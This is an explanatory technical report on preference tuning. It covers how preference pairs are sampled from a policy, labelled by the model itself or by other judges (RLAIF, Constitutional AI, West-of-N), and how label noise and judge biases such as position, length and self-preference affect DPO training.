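# Building preference pairs from a language model's own samples, and having the model label them itself

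## What a preference pair is, where its responses come from and who labels it

Preference tuning is one of the later stages of training a language model. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate example answers. It can answer a request in many ways, some much better than others, and preference tuning makes the better ones more likely. The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse).

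Developers use comparisons because many requests have no correct answer to imitate. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two chatbots that each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers could say which poem they like more without being able to write down the rule they used.

The policy is the language model being trained, which generates responses to prompts. The labeller is whatever decides which response in a pair is better. It can be a person, a separate model, a check against a known answer, or the policy itself when prompted to judge. Using the policy as the labeller is called self-labelling.

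### How a pair changes the model

Most methods start from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and sets the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

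The chance that a response is labeled as preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance when the gap is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 3. If the gap is 0, each response has a 50% chance.

A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns one number, its estimate of that hidden score. Training fits it to a set of pairs, with $y_c$ chosen and $y_r$ rejected, by minimising the average of

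$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize the reward model's score for its responses, minus a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the starting model. That copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any reward, the best policy under the penalty has a closed form:

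$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Write $\Delta_\pi(y)$ for $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the amount by which a policy $\pi$ has raised the log-probability of $y$ above the reference model's. Solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y)=\beta\,\Delta_{\pi^*}(y)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only their difference, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

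$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m=\beta\,\big[\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_c)-\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times how much further the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. A training step raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with both changes weighted by $\sigma(-m)$. This weight approaches 1 when the policy has raised the rejected response much further than the chosen one, contrary to the label, and approaches 0 as the margin grows.

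Suppose a policy can write only two responses, A and B, with probability 0.5 each, and A is better. To keep the numbers readable, let $\beta$ and the step size both be 1, which is far larger than in practice. Suppose also that training acts directly on two scores whose difference is the log-odds of A over B. At the start the policy equals the reference, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. One step on a correct label adds 0.5 to A's score and subtracts 0.5 from B's, so the log-odds go from 0 to 1 and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.73. If the label is flipped, so that B is marked as chosen, the probability of A falls to 0.27.

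The next step is less symmetrical. After one correct pair, a second correct label has a weight of only 0.27 and raises A to 0.82, while a flipped label has a weight of 0.73 and lowers A to 0.39, below where it started. If the flipped label comes first and the correct one second, A ends at 0.61. The DPO loss cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the policy has not yet learned, and it gives both a large weight.

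In a real model, a response runs to hundreds of tokens, and a training step can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one falls further, which Lambert calls preference displacement. But the choice of which response to prefer still steers the model as the toy case suggests. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. They ran DPO on pairs of responses, one with three headings and the other with two. When the three-heading response was the chosen one, the model ended at 81.1 headings per response. With the labels reversed it ended at 1.1, and when both responses had three headings it ended at 6.1. Both responses in each pair had fewer headings than the model already averaged, so the model learned from the difference between them.

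The effects on general quality were much smaller. When Geng and colleagues trained an 8B Llama model to favour its own responses over those of a 3B Llama model, its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

### Three choices that are easy to run together

Anyone who builds preference pairs must decide whose responses to use, how many to sample for each prompt, and who or what labels them. A phrase like "self-generated preference data" can leave unclear which of these choices a method has changed.

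In the outline of DPO given by Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes two responses and people label them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later variant, *Online DPO*, in which the current policy writes several responses to each prompt at every step, a reward model scores them all, and the highest- and lowest-scored become the pair. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had the policy write 64 responses per prompt before training and used a separate, off-the-shelf reward model to score them. In the main recipe of Geng and colleagues, a 3B model writes every chosen response and a 1.5B model from the same family writes every rejected one, so none of the responses come from the policy and no judge is needed. The recipe assumes that the bigger model usually does better.

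In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human who compares two responses. Constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known case. The responses ordinarily come from the policy itself. In *West-of-N*, a method that keeps the best and worst of many samples, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) compare data sources and classify RLAIF as on-policy, but fault it for noisy labels. In their formulation, one draws $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the policy, uses a preference model to estimate $P(y_1 \succ y_2)$, and marks $y_1$ as chosen if this probability exceeds 0.5. The preference model may be the policy itself or a separate model.

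| Recipe | Whose responses | Samples per prompt | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO outline (Rafailov and colleagues) | Reference model | 2 | People |
| RLAIF, as Pace and colleagues formulate it | Policy | 2 | A prompted language model |
| Online DPO (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*) | Current policy | Several | Reward model |
| CroCo (Zhang and colleagues) | Policy, before training | 64 | Reward model |
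| Delta learning (Geng and colleagues) | Two small models | 1 from each | Model size |

"Own samples" refers to where the responses come from and "self-labelling" to who labels them, so a method can have both. Label quality depends more on whether the method labels whichever two responses come up, or selects or constructs a pair in which the better response is easier to identify.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the second should help. If the true scores of two responses differ by 0.2, a labeller who follows the formula gets the order wrong 45% of the time, compared with less than 5% for a gap of 3. Wrong labels on close pairs are also hard to correct afterwards. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove that even someone who knew the true gap $d$ exactly, and started with even odds that a label was flipped, would misjudge whether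 it was flipped with probability at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is also 45% at a gap of 0.2.

These formulas use the true gap, but whoever builds the pairs has only the labeller's estimate of it. Picking the highest and lowest of many scores also tends to pick out the labeller's largest mistakes.

### Why on-policy responses are wanted

A response is on-policy if it comes from the current policy, and off-policy if it comes from another model, a human or an old checkpoint. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts responses from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. It describes a compromise in which one batch is sampled before training, so that the labeller doesn't have to be called throughout.

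The argument for on-policy data is that a DPO gradient step acts on the probabilities of the two texts in the pair. If the policy would almost never write either text, any benefit has to come from generalisation. If it wrote both, the rejected response is a mistake it really makes and the chosen one is something it can already do. Pairs also become outdated during training because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out, the policy comes to write text that looks nothing like the pairs in a fixed dataset.

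The evidence is mostly favourable. Zhang and colleagues worked with multilingual models of 3 and 9 billion parameters and found that off-policy responses reduced the benefit of their method, but sampling new responses during training gave no improvement over the single batch sampled beforehand.

To isolate the effect of where responses come from, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used the same preference model to label both on-policy and off-policy pairs. They tested three models from 2023 and 2024, measuring length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. Llama-3-8B gained 9.45 points from its own responses and 3.14 from off-policy ones. Zephyr-7B gained more from off-policy responses, 12.65 points compared with 5.58 from its own. Phi-2 lost 1.60 points with its own responses and gained 0.16 with off-policy ones,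 but these changes are too small to be strong evidence.

After a first round of training on off-policy pairs, Zephyr gained 12.51 points from on-policy pairs but only 3.00 from additional off-policy pairs. Sun and colleagues infer that a model needs varied responses early in alignment, and that high-quality responses matter more later. A weak policy's own samples may not contain the behaviour it needs to learn.

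On-policy sampling seems a sensible default, but some strong recipes do without it. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 models of November 2024 seemed to show that some of the responses had to come from the model being trained. A year later, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from a 32B Qwen model and their rejected ones from a 0.6B Qwen model. Geng and colleagues' small-model recipe matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

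### Label noise, and what to measure it against

Label noise is the share of pairs whose order disagrees with a reference, so it depends on the choice of reference, and each of the usual ones has a defect. It also depends on the treatment of ties. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) classifies labels as clean, flipped or tied, where a tied pair has no order clear enough to teach. If the format forces a choice on such a pair, the label is close to random.

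Human judgement is the natural reference, since most preference tuning aims at human approval. But people do not reliably agree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same responses again after three days and took the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When the first verdict was only "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29. These samples are small, but there is no sign that the true rate is near 100%.

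Agreement between people varies with the task and the answer format. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on 300 prompts, while *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that two experts who judged the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Ties may account for part of this variation. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs. In 63% of the disagreements, one annotator called a tie and another picked a winner. Annotators who both picked a winner agreed well.

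An unreliable reference inflates the measured noise. If a labeller is wrong on 10% of pairs and the reference on 20%, independently, they will disagree on 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). Even a perfect labeller would disagree with this reference on 20%. One remedy is to count only the items on which people agree, though this leaves out the hard pairs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people agreed fully on about a quarter of items. A model judge matched them on 93% of those items when it gave binary verdicts, but on only 63% when it used a graded scale. Its accuracy closely followed the level of human agreement.

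A stronger model is a cheaper and more consistent reference than human labellers. The model judges in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because models can share a bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are the reverse. One known bias is that models favour their own responses.

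The choice of judge can change a result. The 3B model that Zhang and colleagues tuned beat its starting version in all seven languages of their main comparison when one judge was used. It fell slightly below parity in English and Danish with another judge, which was less accurate on a multilingual test of judges. If the labeller and the reference it is checked against have the same bias, the measured noise will be too low. This is a particular danger when a policy labels its own responses and a similar model checks the labels.

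Labeling responses by checking their answers avoids both problems, but only where the answers can be checked. A program can compare the final number in a mathematics solution with the known one, but it has no such answer to check for a goldfish poem. Labels based on final answers also miss errors in the reasoning, as Lambert notes of reward models trained on such answers. And they don't rank two correct solutions, even if one is far clearer.

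Flipped labels harm training. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen model from 2024 on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labeled by GPT-4, after flipping a share of the labels at random. A reward model compared the result with a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means no harm. DPO won 45.9% of comparisons with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. Their own method, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the policy, stayed between 53% and 55%. However, it flagged only 30–31% of the flipped pairs, and at most half of the pairs it flagged were flipped.

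Random flips also do less harm than consistent errors, because they partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. A labeller that always favours the longer response makes errors in the same direction, and the jump from 5.9 headings to 81.1 shows how much DPO can amplify a small but consistent difference.

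## RLAIF: the model picks the better of its own two outputs

When the policy labels its own outputs in RLAIF, the labels help only where recognising a better response is easier than writing one. Many RLAIF experiments do not test this, because their labeller is a larger model or one with different training.

### From two samples to a label

Later work mostly follows the procedure that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to make an Anthropic assistant less harmful without asking people which responses were harmful. For each prompt, they sampled two responses and put them in a multiple-choice question as options A and B, along with a principle for choosing between them. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The question ends with "The answer is:", so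 the labelling model's next token should be A or B.

The labeller doesn't actually have to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and rescaling the two that matter gives

$$p_A=\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}=\sigma\big(\log P(\text{A})-\log P(\text{B})\big).$$

If the two log-probabilities are −0.7 and −1.6, then $p_A=\sigma(0.9)=0.71$. A hard label simply marks response A as chosen. A soft label keeps the 0.71 as a target for the reward model, whose loss becomes

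$$\mathcal{L}=-p_A\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p_A)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

This loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is 0.9. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The difference matters most for close pairs. If $p_A$ is 0.52, the soft-label loss is lowest at a gap of only 0.08, which does little harm if B is actually better. With a hard label, the same pair counts as a clear win for A. The standard DPO loss uses hard labels.

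Soft labels gave Bai and colleagues much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is because the labeller's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Asking the labeller to reason in writing first improved its accuracy but spoiled the calibration. The reasoning usually contained the choice before the answer token, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. As a crude fix, they forced every probability into the range from 40% to 60%, which limits the score gap that a label can imply between the two responses to 0.41. Without this limit, the policy learned to write more extreme responses.

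According to Lambert, having the judge explain its reasoning and then select an answer is now more common than comparing the probabilities of A and B. Developers who have the judge explain first get a hard label unless they sample several verdicts per pair.

### Which model did the labelling

In Bai and colleagues' experiments, a different model from the policy labels the policy's responses, although they write that the language model itself generates the harmlessness labels. The responses come from the starting policy, a pretrained model fine-tuned on harmless revisions of harmful answers. The labeller is usually a pretrained language model with a few example judgements in its prompt. For labels with written reasoning, they used an assistant trained only for helpfulness, because it wrote better reasoning.

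The labeller judged one pair for each of 182,831 prompts, using a principle drawn at random each time from a set of 16. A reward model trained on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness then guided reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because these crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive answers, which the people who made the older labels had probably preferred. With too much training, the policy could add phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts.

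In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) came closer to self-labelling, using Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023. In the main experiment, the large model labelled pairs of summaries and the extra-small model was the policy. People preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 71% of the time, compared with 73% when humans supplied the labels. When the labeller was also the extra-small model, the figure was 68%, not significantly different from 71%.

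Even this was not full self-labelling, because the labeller was a general instruction-tuned model, while the policy had been further trained on summaries. The pairs also came from an existing dataset, not from the policy. Only an experiment on helpful dialogue used the same checkpoint as both labeller and starting policy, and it involved no pairs. The model scored single responses from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and people preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of the time. So a model's judgement of its own output contains usable information, but the experiment did not test how well the model ranks two samples.

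In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own samples. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B simultaneously to imitate the chosen responses in a set of human comparisons and to answer A or B when asked which response in a pair was better. They then made two copies of the model, training one as the policy and keeping the other frozen. At each training step, the policy wrote two new responses, the frozen copy picked the better one, and DPO updated the policy.

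On human comparisons held back from training, the judge agreed with people about 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the self-judging policy won 44.88% of the time. Ordinary DPO on the human pairs had a win rate of 35.14%, and reinforcement learning with the separate reward model had one of 33.46%.

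Much of the gain came from fresh samples. When the frozen copy labelled responses sampled before training, the win rate was only 32.03%. Using the current policy as the labeller, so that the labeller changed along with the policy, gave 42.38%, slightly lower than when the frozen copy labelled fresh samples.

The advantage nearly disappeared on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, where the self-judging policy scored 80.75% and DPO 80.25%. The method also needs a preference dataset to begin with. In the first experiment, the labeller learned partly from 43,835 human comparisons.

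*Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic used self-ranking to train traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness into Claude 3, a commercial model. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, was shown the list of traits, and produced several responses to each message. It then ranked the responses by how well they fitted the traits, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. Human researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude still ranks possible responses and that the rankings can help train future versions, in which case the labeller is an earlier version of the model being trained.

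Neither post gives an error rate for the rankings, so they show that a leading developer finds the method useful but not how accurate it is. An open version of character training from 2025 does not use self-ranking. According to *Character training side effects*, a stronger model that has seen the desired traits writes every chosen response, and the model in training writes every rejected one.

### Close pairs

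Two samples from one policy for the same prompt are often similar. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, warn that they may not differ enough to be useful. In their tests on Llama 2 models, RLAIF reduced the harm score, assigned by a separate model, from 6.28 to 6.12 for the 7B version and from 6.05 to 5.13 for the 13B version. Both models had the problem of similar samples, so the 7B version's smaller improvement suggests that its poor judging also limited the results. To get responses that differ more, Liu and colleagues prompt for one good and one bad response, an idea from an earlier method, RLCD.

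A judge can seem accurate overall and still do badly on such pairs. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested judges on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four responses to each. One judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over the whole set, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help a judge choose between two responses to the same prompt. The scores were also so coarse that 67% of pairs tied.

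Asking the judge to compare the responses directly worked far better than having it score them separately. In a test with two responses per prompt, choosing by separate scores achieved 21.1% of the gain that a perfect choice would have had over a random one, and direct comparison achieved 61.2%. If each pair is weighted by its quality gap, a judge with accuracy $a$ achieves $2a-1$ of the possible gain, so direct comparison was about 81% accurate and separate scoring about 61%. This is a good argument for the RLAIF format.

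*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) treats a small gap in quality between two outputs as a common cause of judges contradicting themselves and disagreeing with people. It also points out that the pairs that contribute most to measured inconsistency often matter least for ranking models. Errors on close pairs matter more in training, because a hard label gives a close pair as much weight as an obvious one.

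A judge's stated confidence may not reveal which pairs are doubtful. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested models on a similar task, deciding which of two passages better answers a search query. When the models picked a winner, they were right more than 85% of the time, and most of their failures were ties. But Gemma, one of the models, averaged a confidence of 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. Its soft labels would be almost as extreme when wrong as when right. Bai and colleagues' good results with soft labels therefore depend on calibration, which anyone who changes the labeller has to check again.

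### The order of the options

A language model may favour option A or option B regardless of what the responses contain. The usual fix is to ask twice, swapping the responses the second time, and average each response's two probabilities. If the model gives 80% to whichever response comes first, each response averages (0.8 + 0.2)/2, or 50%, so neither is preferred.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues measured this bias on summaries by counting how often a labeller picked the same position in both orders. The last column below, added for this report, is a rough estimate of the labeller's accuracy on the remaining pairs, calculated from its overall accuracy. It assumes that the averaged labels were right half the time on the pairs where the labeller picked the same position.

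| Labeller | Same position picked in both orders | Agreement with people, all pairs | Implied agreement, remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | 78.0% | 84% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | 73.8% | 80% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | 62.7% | 79% |

By this calculation, the smallest model was nearly as accurate as the middle one on pairs where the order of the responses did not decide its verdict. Its true accuracy on those pairs may be lower, since averaging can keep some useful information even when the model picks the same position in both orders. The large model was biased towards the first response, and the two smaller ones towards the second. All the agreement figures come from pairs on which a human annotator was highly confident, so they are probably too high for ordinary pairs.

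Training on the smallest model's labels still worked, as the 68% win rate shows, probably in part because swapping had turned much of the bias into random error, which partly cancels out in training. A reward model trained on these labels matched people's preferences on 66.4% of a separate set of comparisons, slightly more often than the labeller had on its own test set. The two sets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

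### Length, and what a consistency check misses

Swapping the order of two responses cannot remove a preference for longer ones, because the same response is longer in either order. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested for this preference in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They had Vicuna-7B write 100 responses to each of three creative prompts, then had GPT-4 compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer response when the difference in length was large.

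That result alone doesn't prove a bias, since the longer responses might have been better. Saito and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's choices with existing human labels. GPT-4 usually agreed with the person who had chosen the longer response, and often disagreed with the person who had chosen the shorter one. People in this dataset also tended to prefer longer responses, but GPT-4's preference was stronger.

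Length also inflates the apparent benefit of training. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated what their win rates would have been if both policies had written summaries of equal length. The win rate fell from 68% to 59% with the extra-small labeller and from 71% to 59% with the large one, so the policies had improved by about half as much as the raw figures suggest.

Other judges prefer shorter text. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) wanted to make a small Chinese model's essays sound less machine-written. The policy, based on Qwen3-0.6B, wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts. A separate model, GLM-5.3-Flash, judged 382 pairs of these responses twice, once in each order. Qian kept the 307 pairs on which the two verdicts agreed.

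The first training run used 89 of these pairs, and the trained policy won 83% of 24 comparisons with the starting policy, counting ties as half a win. The second run used 240 pairs, and the median output fell to 75 characters, from 237 for the starting policy. The length specified in the prompts was about 300. The chosen response was the shorter one in 68% of the kept pairs, and DPO amplified this moderate preference into the large drop in length.

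A short calculation shows why the filter did not catch the problem. Suppose a judge is right with probability $a$ on each pass and its errors are independent. The two verdicts then agree on a share $a^2+(1-a)^2$ of pairs, and the agreed labels are right with probability

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1-a)^2}.$$

Qian kept 80% of the pairs, which would imply that $a$ is 0.89 and that 98% of the kept labels were correct. But a judge that favours shorter responses makes the same error in both passes. Comparing the two passes can reveal random errors and position bias, but not a consistent preference for the wrong thing.

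Qian tried using only pairs whose responses were within 30 characters of each other in length. This helped somewhat, but the outputs stayed short, apparently because a colloquial style tends to be brief. A better remedy was to add a small loss term that rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability. The median length recovered to 156 characters, and the policy still won 77% of comparisons with the starting policy. The same judge model labeled the training pairs and judged the final comparisons, so the win rates could share its biases, although the fall in length was measured without a judge.

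### Errors the labeller shares with the policy

Some pairs differ in ways that the labeller cannot assess. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT as the labeller, showing it each pair in both orders and having it reason before giving a verdict. Excluding ties, human checkers agreed with its labels 78% of the time on open questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT tended to reward detail and attractive style over correctness. Human evaluators preferred the policy's responses more often after it was trained on these labels, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58%.

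The fix was to give the labeller the known answers and have it check correctness first. This raised accuracy to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions, and the satisfaction rate then rose by 2.08% over the starting policy. Current models are far better at such problems than the ChatGPT of early 2024, so the original error rates are out of date. But the link between solving and judging has held in later tests. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how well a model performs a task and how accurately it judges answers to it.

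A policy that labels its own samples most needs correct labels on the questions it gets wrong, but its judgement is weakest on those questions. Suppose it gives the wrong year for an event in 70% of its samples and the right year in 30%. Two samples will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If the policy judges by the same false belief, it will prefer the wrong year in all of those pairs, whatever the order of the options, and training will make the error more frequent.

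The 2025 tests partly support this worry. Models still favoured their own wrong answers on questions where they did badly. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong they were more likely to prefer their own answer.

Having the model reason at length before giving its verdict reduced the problem, probably because it gives the model a second chance to work out the answer. In the older PaLM 2 experiments, reasoning helped only a little. With a simple prompt, it raised the model's agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries and from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness. Sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the verdicts made the labels worse.

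### A preference for its own text

Judges often favour their own responses over those of other models. Saito and colleagues point out that this matters when judges rank different models, but much less in RLAIF, where both responses come from the same one. The reason resembles the cancellation of $Z(x)$ in DPO. Suppose a judge scores a response by its quality $q(y)$ plus a bonus $b$ for text of its own. When it compares two of its own responses, both get the bonus:

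$$[q(y_1)+b]-[q(y_2)+b]=q(y_1)-q(y_2).$$

The bonus does not fully cancel if it is larger for one response than for the other. If the bonus is $b\,t(y)$, where $t(y)$ measures how typical a response is of the model's usual style, the comparison contains an extra term, $b\,[t(y_1)-t(y_2)]$. This term can decide a close pair in favor of the more typical response, and DPO would then strengthen the model's habits of phrasing. Saito and colleagues did not test for this, so it remains a possibility.

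Self-preference can also affect the labels when the pairs include responses from several models. Li and colleagues collected nine responses per prompt, some from their policy and some from other models, including ChatGPT, which was also the labeller.

The bias may be smaller than early studies suggested. A judge that cannot answer a question may pick its own wrong answer simply because it is uncertain. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates uncertainty from self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, it isn't favoring its own text. In reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

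This is only partly reassuring for self-labelling. An unsure judge's errors are mostly random, but a misconception shared by both models would also lead the judge to vote for the replacement, and the test would not count this as self-preference. A policy can therefore have little bias towards its own text and still approve the false claims it would write.

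## West-of-N: keeping the best and worst of many samples

Labellers make most of their mistakes on pairs whose responses are similar in quality. West-of-N, the method of Pace and colleagues, avoids most of these pairs by sampling many responses to each prompt and keeping only two. A preference model ranks the responses, and the highest-ranked becomes the chosen response and the lowest-ranked the rejected one. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N".

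West-of-N produces a reward model, which reinforcement learning can then use to train the policy. The policy writes the responses, and an earlier preference model, usually trained on human comparisons, labels them. The new reward model learns partly from those labels, so the method is a form of self-training for the reward model. Other researchers were using the same kind of best-and-worst pairs for DPO at about the same time.

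### The algorithm

The inputs are a policy, a set of labelled pairs and a set of prompts without labels.

1. Train a base preference model on the labelled pairs. For a prompt $x$ and two responses, it estimates $P_\theta(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that $y_1$ is better.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, sample a pool of $N$ responses from the policy.
3. Compare the responses in the pool and keep the two that the base model orders with the most confidence. Call the preferred one $y_{\text{best}}$ and the other $y_{\text{worst}}$.
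4. Optionally, discard the pairs with low confidence or low likelihood.
5. Train a new reward model on an equal mixture of the original pairs and the new ones.

The base model in the main experiments is pairwise, meaning it compares two responses and picks the better one. The new reward model is pointwise, meaning it scores one response at a time, as reinforcement learning requires. Pairwise models tend to be more accurate when trained on the same data, but they make step 3 compute-intensive because a pool of 64 responses contains 2,016 different pairs.

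Pace and colleagues therefore approximate the two extremes with an elimination tournament. They first compare the 64 responses in 32 random pairs. They then compare the winners with each other, keeping the better response of each pair until one remains, which takes 31 more comparisons. They do the same with the losers, keeping the worse response each time, for 94 comparisons in total. This saves comparisons, but one wrong verdict in the first round can put the best response among the losers.

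The confidence filter in step 4 ranks the new pairs by $P_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\succ y_{\text{worst}}\mid x)$ and drops those below a cutoff. The likelihood filter does the same with $\log\pi(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)+\log\pi(y_{\text{worst}}\mid x)$, to remove responses that the policy would rarely write. Performance on validation data determines both cutoffs. Every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so the likelihood filter probably also removes many longer responses.

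### Why extremes are easier to label

A simple statistical model shows how much the selection can help. Suppose each response has a true quality $q$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the labeller sees only a score $s=q+e$, where the error $e$ is an independent standard normal. Quality and error have the same variance, so on average half of any unusually high score is error. Given $s$, the true quality has mean $s/2$ and variance $1/2$.

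If two responses have scores that differ by $D$, the difference in their true quality has mean $D/2$ and variance $1/2+1/2=1$. The higher-scoring response is therefore really better with probability $\Phi(D/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Choosing the pair by score changes which values of $D$ occur, but it doesn't change this formula, which already conditions on the scores.

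The scores of two random responses differ by a normal variable with variance 4, so half the absolute difference is distributed like $|Z|$ for a standard normal $Z$. Since $\Phi(|Z|)$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, its average is 0.75, and the labeller orders a random pair correctly 75% of the time.

For the best and worst of $N$, the scores have standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so $D=\sqrt2\,R_N$, where $R_N$ is the range of $N$ standard normals. The accuracy is

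$$P_N=\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(R_N/\sqrt2)\big].$$

With four samples, numerical integration over the distribution of $R_4$ gives 89% correct labels. Putting the average range of four standard normals, 2.06, into $\Phi$ gives 93%, which is too high because in some pools all four scores are close together. With 64 samples, the range averages 4.69 and the same integration gives 99.9%, or about one wrong label in 900.

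The labeller orders nearly all the pairs correctly because the selection leaves almost no hard ones, not because it has become better at judging. Its scores still exaggerate the difference in quality within a pair. The best and worst of 64 samples are 6.6 points apart on average by score, but only 3.3 apart in true quality.

### What breaks the calculation

The example assumes that the true quality of the policy's responses and the labeller's scoring errors both have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of true quality is $\tau$ instead, the accuracy becomes $\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\tau R_N/\sqrt2)]$. For $\tau=0.2$, the labeller is right on 56% of random pairs and on about 75% of best-and-worst pairs from 64 samples. If all the responses are equally good, the label is random however many samples the policy draws.

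A confidence filter may not catch this. At $\tau=0.2$, the highest and lowest scores are still 4.8 points apart on average, and nearly all of that gap is error. Confidence calculated by assuming $\tau=1$ would be 99% for a label that has a 75% chance of being right.

Errors may also be larger at the extremes than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose 1% of responses, regardless of quality, contain a stock phrase that adds 10 points to the score. The phrase determines the label in about 2% of random pairs. But 47% of pools of 64 contain at least one response with the phrase ($1-0.99^{64}$), and in those pools such a response is chosen as the best. About 96% of the labels are still correct, because the rejected response really is the worst of the pool and an average response usually beats it. A low rate of label noise can therefore hide the fact that almost half the pairs teach the new reward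 model to favour the phrase.

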